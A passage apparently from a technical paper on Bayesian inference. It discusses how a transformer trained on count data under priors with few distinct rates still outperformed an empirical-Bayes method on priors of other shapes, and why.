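A new form of prior can separate the two explanations only if the hierarchical Bayesian and the Bayesian told the true prior make different predictions, as they do for the second weight in the table. Some new forms would not meet this condition. Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate rates from counts, using only priors that allow at most ten distinct rates. On priors of other shapes, it still beat a standard method that fits the prior to each new data set. Their explanation is that the exact Bayesian's posterior over priors concentrates on those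 that generate nearly the same data as the true one, and that priors with a few distinct rates can produce nearly the same counts as any other prior.
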